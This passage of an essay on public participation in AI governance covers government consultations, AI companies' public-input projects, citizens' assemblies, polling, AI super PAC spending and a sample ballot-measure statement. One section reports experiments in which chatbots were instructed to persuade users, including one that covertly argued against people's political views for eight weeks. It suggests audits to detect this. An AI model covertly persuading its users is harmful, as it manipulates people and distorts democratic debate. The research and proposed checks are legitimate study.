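| Responses per million people | 1 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| Time from closing to the government's document | About four months | Six days | About five and a half months |

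The American agency announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia also held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, with 549 participants in all. During Australia's consultation, an official inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and this may have made more Australians want to comment.

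Aaronson and Moreno stress that less than 1 per cent of each population replied. A better test of a consultation is whether the comments changed anything. The response rate is a poor test, because a reply from 1 per cent of Americans would mean more than three million comments.

In Colombia, the public comments probably changed very little. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. The American agency wrote in its report that it had sought comments, but did not explain how they had influenced the report. Many anonymous commenters had argued for openness, and the agency recommended against immediate restrictions on open-weight models, so the comments may have had an effect that nobody outside the agency can trace.

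Australia published an interim response that linked concerns to planned measures and answered particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. It also set up an expert group to design safeguards, after submissions asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia, because commenters there could at least find out what the government thought of their arguments. They are right, though, that the expert group was temporary and gave the public no continuing role.

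In an OECD survey of people in rich countries, cited by Aaronson and Moreno, only 32 per cent thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions given in a public consultation.

### What AI companies did with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis. The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar statements and reworded the most widely supported ones as principles. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility.

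Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. This shows that a company can train a model on public input without making it less useful. It is weaker evidence that public principles make models fairer, since the researchers' choices about wording may have affected the result.

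The public-input model was for research, but Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic used one clause from the exercise, a principle about respecting people with disabilities, in a model it released. They say the project could arguably count as a move from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the reasons for the values it wants the model to have. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it described no survey or assembly of the public. The public consultation method it used in 2023 therefore did not become its normal way of writing the document, although Anthropic had shown that the method could work.

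OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, announced in May 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of asking the public how AI should behave. In August 2025 the company itself compared its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries, who had ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and explained why it had not made others. For example, it declined to allow political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass persuasion.

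The Model Spec has used public input at L1, and OpenAI replied to that input better than most governments do. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the document's reorganisation in October 2026 on engineering grounds, saying that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The thousand people surveyed in 2025 could not have endorsed the new structure, because the survey came before it.

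These programmes, like Meta's forums, asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should release a model or how fast it should build the next one. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone can switch to another, but nobody can opt out of an attack by a swarm of AI agents. The companies have therefore consulted the public mainly on decisions where the case for doing so is weaker.

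### What happened to assemblies' recommendations

France's climate convention shows that proposals can be weakened or rejected even after a strong political promise. President Emmanuel Macron told the convention's 150 members that he would send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or the ministries. In June 2020 they made 149 proposals, and he accepted all but three. The environmental news site Reporterre checked each proposal and found that, by spring 2021, about 10 per cent had been adopted unchanged, 37 per cent altered or weakened and 53 per cent rejected. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

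The government's count was much more favourable because it included partial measures. For example, the convention had proposed ending domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. An official can count that as adoption, while a convention member can say the proposal was refused for most of the routes. A fair tally should have a category for weakened proposals and quote the original next to the law. Macron also backed a referendum on putting climate protection in the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

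Snohomish County promised less at the outset. The Everett Herald reported that the council had voted 3–1 to use an assembly and that, after public hearings, it was expected to say which proposals it would or wouldn't implement and why. Jared Mead, one of the two sponsors, doubted that the council could adopt all 35 recommendations but hoped to pass as many as possible. He said he would be disappointed "if we just look at these policy recommendations and file them away" (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Some assembly members feared that the council would not take them seriously.

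Members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and within days *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognized their work. Both sponsors were due to speak at a public discussion on 2 November. The announcement, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, describes the recommendations and the process but mentions no measure that the council had passed. That is only weak evidence of inaction, since an ordinance takes time to draft. But when a council promises to respond without setting a date, it is hard for members to say when it has broken that promise.

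Progress would be easier to judge if the council sorted the recommendations by who can carry them out. The executive could probably tell staff to disclose when AI wrote an email without a new law. Giving residents legal recourse after a data leak would need an ordinance. Members also asked for an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and plan audits. If the council creates the board, the board could also track the other 34 recommendations.

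Ireland has the best record of turning recommendations into national votes. In 2017 its citizens' assembly recommended allowing abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66.4 per cent of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018. But in March 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from a later assembly. The government had changed that assembly's wording, and the amendment on care was weaker than what members had asked for, so the defeat does not show what voters thought of the assembly's own proposals.

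The Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence has called for a citizens' assembly on AI, but it can't convene one itself. In the past, the government has proposed assemblies and both houses have passed resolutions setting their questions and terms. The committee's supporters should therefore press for both an assembly and a requirement that the government reply to it, as in 2016, by a deadline. Most AI policy would not need a constitutional change, so a referendum is unlikely and the government's reply would matter more than it did for abortion.

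Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign released a white paper around the time of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. On 31 July it published recommendations for supporting a citizens' track at the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

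The campaign was therefore still asking for a place after the first Dialogue. Even if it gets one, citizens would only be advising the Dialogue, which can't make rules that bind governments. A place could still be worth having if the UN fixed it on the agenda and governments had to answer in public. A side event that delegates can skip would add little beyond what publishing the results already does.

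### Whether other citizens should defer to a mini-public

Mini-publics have so far had too little power, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that it would be wrong to give them much more. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she says that people govern themselves only if they can accept the laws they live under as reasonable, or challenge them. If a mini-public's decision is binding, everyone outside it has to obey people they did not choose and can't remove. She calls this "blind deference" and thinks it is a poor basis for democracy even when the decision is good.

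She also sees a tension between two common arguments for mini-publics, that they mirror the population and that they improve their members' opinions. Suppose 40 per cent of a country wants to halt the training of larger AI models, and so do 40 of an assembly's 100 members. After three weekends of evidence, 65 members want a halt. The assembly no longer mirrors the country because its members have learned something. Most people outside it still oppose a halt, and some of them may have thought about it for years. They don't gain a reason to change their minds by being told that they would have done so in the assembly.

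Deferring to an assembly differs from deferring to judges or members of parliament, which people do all the time. Voters can remove their representatives, and a losing party can often appeal against a judge's ruling, but an assembly usually breaks up once it has reported, so nobody is left to hold responsible.

Landemore, who defends using citizens' assemblies as legislatures, replies that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of holding power, which elections do not. But that chance may be very small. If 1,000 people a year served on national assemblies in a country with 50 million adults, someone who stayed eligible for 60 years would have about a 1 in 830 chance of serving.

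The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren reply that citizens can use a mini-public as a trusted source without giving it the final decision, much as someone might rely on a friend who has read a contract carefully. This trust isn't blind if people can see who took part, what evidence the participants heard and how they voted. Anyone who disagrees can still campaign and vote the other way.

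Lafont's objection is therefore strong against L3 and above, unless all voters make the binding decision in a referendum. It hardly applies to a duty to reply or a guaranteed vote in parliament. She supports using mini-publics to challenge existing policy and alert the public to questions it has neglected. An assembly that wanted slower AI development could publish its reasons and force a parliamentary debate, and people outside the assembly could then debate those reasons too.

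Approving individual AI models is a harder case, because a country can't hold a referendum every few months. A parliament might want to give the decision to a standing citizens' panel instead. Lafont's argument would favour giving that panel a short mandate, requiring it to publish its reasons and letting parliament overrule it. Those limits would bring an L3 panel closer to L2, which is probably as much power as a small group chosen by lot should have over everyone else.

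### Participation as public relations

Some critics worry that public participation can be a sham. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked consultation as tokenism, because officials could listen and then do what they had always intended. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of AI and warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look legitimate.

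The business case for public input gives these critics some support. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes cost substantially less than complying with regulation after the fact, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. They mean this as encouragement, but a company could read it as advice to hold a forum in order to avoid regulation. For example, a forum on a chatbot's manners could help the company avoid a law on dangerous capabilities.

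They reply that organisations need practice, and that comparing them with their own past efforts is more useful than comparing them with an ideal. A clear scale also helps outsiders to expose a company that claims to be more democratic than it is. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, yet the paper grades Meta's forums on AI only L1, so the scale can be used to criticise a sponsor that some of its authors know well.

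The argument that experiments gave AI companies practice with public deliberation was persuasive in 2023, when the methods were new to them. But practice should lead to commitments, and Anthropic's 2026 constitution did not build on its earlier experiment. OpenAI moved from funding experiments to changing its own document, but it still chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

Publicity can also backfire on the sponsor. Meta published its participants' opposition to romantic chatbots, and this made the guidelines that leaked in 2025 harder to defend. A selfish motive matters less if the promise is binding, because the company must keep it even if it only wanted good publicity.

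### Telling a commitment from a show

An organiser, a journalist or someone deciding whether to accept an invitation can check for several signs that a government or company will act on the result. Most are visible before the first session.

1. **The promise comes from whoever can keep it.** In Snohomish that would have meant the county executive as well as the council. In a company it would mean the board or chief executive, because a research team can't delay a product.
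2. **The promise has a date and a default.** The sponsor says what happens if it misses the deadline, such as an automatic public hearing.
3. **One possible answer would cost the sponsor something.** A company that asks about a chatbot's tone risks little. It risks much more if it asks whether to delay a release.
4. **The sponsor has left time to change its plans.** Colombia's six days between closing the consultation and publishing the roadmap left little room for anything beyond small edits.
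5. **The reply quotes each recommendation and marks it accepted, weakened or refused.** Instant acceptance of nearly everything, as in France, can be a warning, because it suggests that nobody has worked out the costs.
6. **Somebody else checks a year later.** The members or an independent body should do the counting, with money set aside for it from the start.

A company can make its promise harder to break by giving an outsider the right to enforce it. For example, it could promise in contracts with its largest customers not to release a model above a certain capability until it has published a point-by-point reply to a citizens' panel. Those customers could then sue if it broke the promise, a right nobody would have if it had made the promise only in a blog post.

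For an assembly on the pace of AI development, the incoming chair of a Senate committee could make a similar promise in January 2027. She can't guarantee a full Senate vote, but she has a lot of influence over the committee's agenda. She could write: "The committee will publish a reply to each recommendation within 60 days and hold a recorded vote on the assembly's draft text within 90. If we miss either date, members of the assembly will question the committee at a public hearing the following week." If she refuses to sign this, the organisers should tell people in the invitation that their report may get no answer.

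## Informing people who take no part

Most voters will never hear of an assembly, even if a Senate committee answers all its recommendations. They still elect the committee's members, and they learn about AI mainly from news reports, advertisements and chatbots.

### What Americans say they want

In September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development, and 64 per cent called it "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half said the same about competing with China. Thirty-nine per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *More Anxious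 than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that Americans trust independent experts most to regulate AI.

The answer options in a poll affect how dissatisfied the public looks. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 people to rate the government's efforts to regulate AI as "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount".

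| | Quinnipiac | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Wants more done | 74% ("not enough") | 65% ("too little") |
| Content, or wants less | 13% ("enough") | 34% (26% "about right", 8% "too much") |
| Don't know | 13% | 1% |

The two polls had different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But a middle option gives people with no strong complaint something to choose. A campaigner could accurately quote the 74 per cent, and a lobbyist the 34 per cent.

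America's New Majority Project, a conservative campaign group, asked people about the pace of AI policy, raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. It reports that support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, which means two-thirds still didn't choose that option. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but gives no percentages for that question. The China argument therefore persuades some people, but probably not a majority.

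People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". The survey firm Second Raven asked 500 Americans whether they agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that 62 per cent of those who considered only their own lives agreed, compared with 31 per cent of those who also considered society. The firm has an interest in showing that ordinary surveys miss something, though the gap is large. A poll about limits on frontier AI should name the limit and describe the models it covers.

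### What people know

Many surveys measure how familiar people feel with AI rather than how much they know about it. For example, younger Americans are more likely than older ones to say they understand it well, according to CBS News.

Actual tests of knowledge are rarer. In December 2022 Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults to recognise AI in six everyday uses, such as product recommendations, and 30 per cent got all six right. That was before most people had tried a chatbot, so the share may be higher now. In Meta's 2023 forum, many participants still got basic questions about chatbots wrong after a weekend of discussion.

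A survey question about China comes close to a test of knowledge. In June 2026, 36 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12 per cent said the United States was ahead, 18 per cent said the two were equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure. The 12 per cent were right about released models. Some of the others may have been thinking of robots or factories, where the comparison is different. A voter who believes that China already leads will judge the argument "if we slow down, China wins" differently from one who knows that American models are some months ahead.

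### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums to influence elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that these networks and other AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
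| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

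Axios reported the totals raised in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans together gave Leading the Future $125 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors and passes money to three super PACs. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for other purposes lets the nonprofit spend more of its other money on campaigning.

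Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks spent about $23 million on Bores, or 29 per cent of the $79 million. They then largely avoided close contests. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, which Leading the Future's committees spent on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

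Voters learned very little about AI from the advertisements. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees paid for similar advertisements for candidates of both parties in Texas. A viewer of these advertisements could not have learned from them what either network wanted Congress to do.

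Voters may also struggle to find out who made an advertisement. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, a watchdog accused two of Leading the Future's committees of routing over 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*. Campaigns spent $137 million on advertisements made with AI, whatever their subject, and more than 70 per cent of the AI videos had no disclaimer, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

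### Claims from people with a stake

Groups on every side also commission polls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, reported in October 2025 that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That wording leaves out how long such proof might take. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

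In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, which advises Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people about AI and jobs and reported that 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers (Blue Rose Research, 2026). ITIF, a think tank with technology companies among its donors, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the survey used leading questions and was designed to test Democratic messages, but accepted that the underlying worries were real. Whoever funds ITIF, anyone can check its criticism by reading the survey questions.

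One-sided information can change policy views even when it concerns a side issue. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's environmental effects, and those people became less supportive of regulating AI. An accurate advertisement about energy savings could therefore weaken support for a safety law unrelated to energy.

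### When the words change

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in official documents, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, but under the order the term would also cover software that sorts a tax office's letters.

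Using "superintelligence" for today's AI makes official documents harder to follow. When Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, they mean a future technology, but a reader who knows the term from a federal website might think they want to restrict today's chatbots. Someone who searches government records for "artificial intelligence" will miss newer documents. If pollsters adopt the new term, a change in the answers could come from the wording rather than from a shift in opinion. They can measure the effect of the wording by giving half of each sample the old term and half the new one.

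### How well AI persuades

Some people now learn about politics from chatbots. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Two experiments show roughly what a chatbot could do if its developer told it to persuade its users.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

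| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The AI's advantage came mostly from writing more, and faster. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional canvassers did.

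The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. But the effects faded, and when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot used by one of three groups secretly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at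 the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, though a broader three-question index showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The hidden persuasion had few chances to work, since the subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. But people who encountered it more often weren't more persuaded. The group also rated its chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

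In the debate about AI, a chatbot that gives one-sided answers to direct questions is therefore a greater risk than one that inserts opinions into recipes. Suppose a fifth of voters ask a chatbot about a ballot measure on AI, and half of them disagree with its developer. If the chatbot argued as effectively as the one in the open conversation, it would move about 2 per cent of the electorate to the developer's side. Most of that effect might wear off within a year, but the vote could be held before then.

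Neither experiment shows that any company does this. Both instructed models to persuade, and neither tested a chatbot arguing about how its own developer should be regulated. But developers have a direct financial interest in that subject, so it deserves checking. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. Auditors could put the same 200 questions about AI policy to every major chatbot each month, have a supporter and an opponent of regulation mark the answers, and publish any sudden change. A voter can run a smaller check by asking chatbots from two rival companies for the best case on each side.

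### A small panel that writes for all voters

Oregon has tried sending voters a summary of what a mini-public learned. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state legislature first authorised for the 2010 election, organisers draw about 20 to 24 voters by lot. The panel studies one ballot measure for several days, questions both campaigns and independent specialists, and writes a single page. The page gives the best arguments for and against the measure and the findings that a large majority of the panel considers reliable. The state prints it in the official pamphlet it mails to voters.

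John Gastil and colleagues tested the first of these pages, on a measure about mandatory prison sentences, in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018). In an online experiment, voters who read the panel's page knew more about the issue than those who hadn't, weighed the values at stake differently and were less likely to support the measure. A telephone survey of actual voters gave more mixed results. Kristinn Már and Gastil later found, in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (2020), that such pages improved the accuracy of voters' beliefs even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

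This is the best evidence for any of the remedies here, because researchers randomly assigned people to read the page or not. Oregon's review also partly answers Lafont's worry about blind deference, because voters passed the sentencing measure even though the 2010 panel had opposed it by 21 to 3. The review's main weakness is its reach, since only about half of the state's voters had heard of it by 2012. The panels also relied on donations rather than the state budget.

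Few votes on AI would suit the method yet, because American ballots include measures on data centres but not on national AI policy. In November 2026 voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures, according to Stan. A panel could have written a page for any of these. Members of Congress could also send their constituents a panel's page on a bill.

### Public technology assessment

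Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects and sets out options for a parliament and the public. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, which published about 750 studies that compared policies without recommending one. In 1984 it published a paper that cast doubt on whether President Reagan's planned missile shield could work, and it refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save money. Its budget was about $22 million a year, or nearly $50 million at 2026 prices, which is much less than the AI super PACs spent on one election.

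From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology ran consensus conferences. For each one, about 14 lay people prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament excluded animals from a state research programme, as the panel had wanted. The board lost its state funding in the early 2010s and carried on as a foundation.

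Several bodies still do technology assessment, including a team in the US Government Accountability Office, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, Germany's Office of Technology Assessment and TA-SWISS. Their main readers are legislators, and there is much less evidence that they inform voters than that they help legislators. Full studies often take a year or more, which is too slow to check claims about the newest models. The British office's short briefing notes are easier to update, and lay people are more likely to read them. A body like this could keep a public page for each disputed claim, such as a claim about the size of the American lead in AI, and date every change.

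### Reporting

Local journalism led to the Snohomish County assembly. In 2025 reporters at Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX obtained, through public records requests, thousands of pages of chat logs showing how officials in the city of Everett used ChatGPT. Jillian Youngblood of Civic Genius told Sanford that this reporting "was the thing that kicked off this civic assembly". Jared Mead, one of the councilmembers behind the assembly, said that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI.

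A single case can't show how often reporting has this effect, but there is broader evidence on local news. In *As Local News Goes, So Goes Citizen Engagement* (2015), Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless found that where newspapers covered a House race less, people were less able to judge the candidates and less likely to vote. Such coverage is often precarious. Sanford, for example, held his post through a fellowship that ran from 2024 to 2026.

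Public records laws cover city governments but not AI companies. The public learned about Meta's chatbot guidelines and the warnings dismissed at OpenAI from the press. Reporters on such stories depend largely on leaks and people willing to talk. Funders who want better reporting on frontier AI could pay a specialist reporter's salary at an existing newsroom for several years, without having any say over the stories. These funders should not be AI companies or campaign groups.

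### A one-page statement on a 60-day wait

Suppose California voters were voting on a law that would make companies wait before using a new model for research. A panel of 24 voters might write the following page. The measure, the panel and its votes are invented, but the evidence is real.

> Measure 12 would make a company that trains a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) wait 60 days before using it to develop a more capable one. The company could still sell the model and use it for safety work. A state office would decide which models count and could fine companies. If you vote no, waiting stays voluntary. At least 18 of the 24 of us agreed on each of these findings. Anthropic already chooses to wait 14 days, but no law makes any company wait. In November 2026 outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before,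 mainly because of AI. The company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. If a new model speeds up research by 20 per cent, the wait sets a company back by about 12 days; if it doubles the speed, the delay is 60 days. In late 2026 the best released American models were about four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Experts disagree about whether 60 days would prevent a serious accident, and whether companies would evade the rule by calling their work safety research. The best reason to vote yes is that testers would have time to find faults before a model helps to build its successor. The best reason to vote no is that companies could move research elsewhere and useful discoveries could come later. We are voters drawn by lot, and we met for five days. A charitable foundation paid for our work, and no AI company or campaign gave money. Our sources and both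 campaigns' objections are in every public library.

The page has to explain what a "no" vote does, because many voters will assume it means no safety at all. It gives the cost as a range and notes that evidence is missing. Campaign advertisements rarely do either. It defines "frontier" and avoids the term "super intelligence". It makes few enough claims that a reader can check them all, which would be impossible with the dozens in a persuasive chatbot conversation. The panel could also print its own vote on the measure, but some readers might copy the majority without reading the reasons.

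Organisers can test a draft before printing it. They could show it to 200 randomly chosen voters, show another 200 only the measure's official title, and ask everyone the same five factual questions. If supporters and opponents of the measure learn very different amounts from the draft, the panel should rewrite it.
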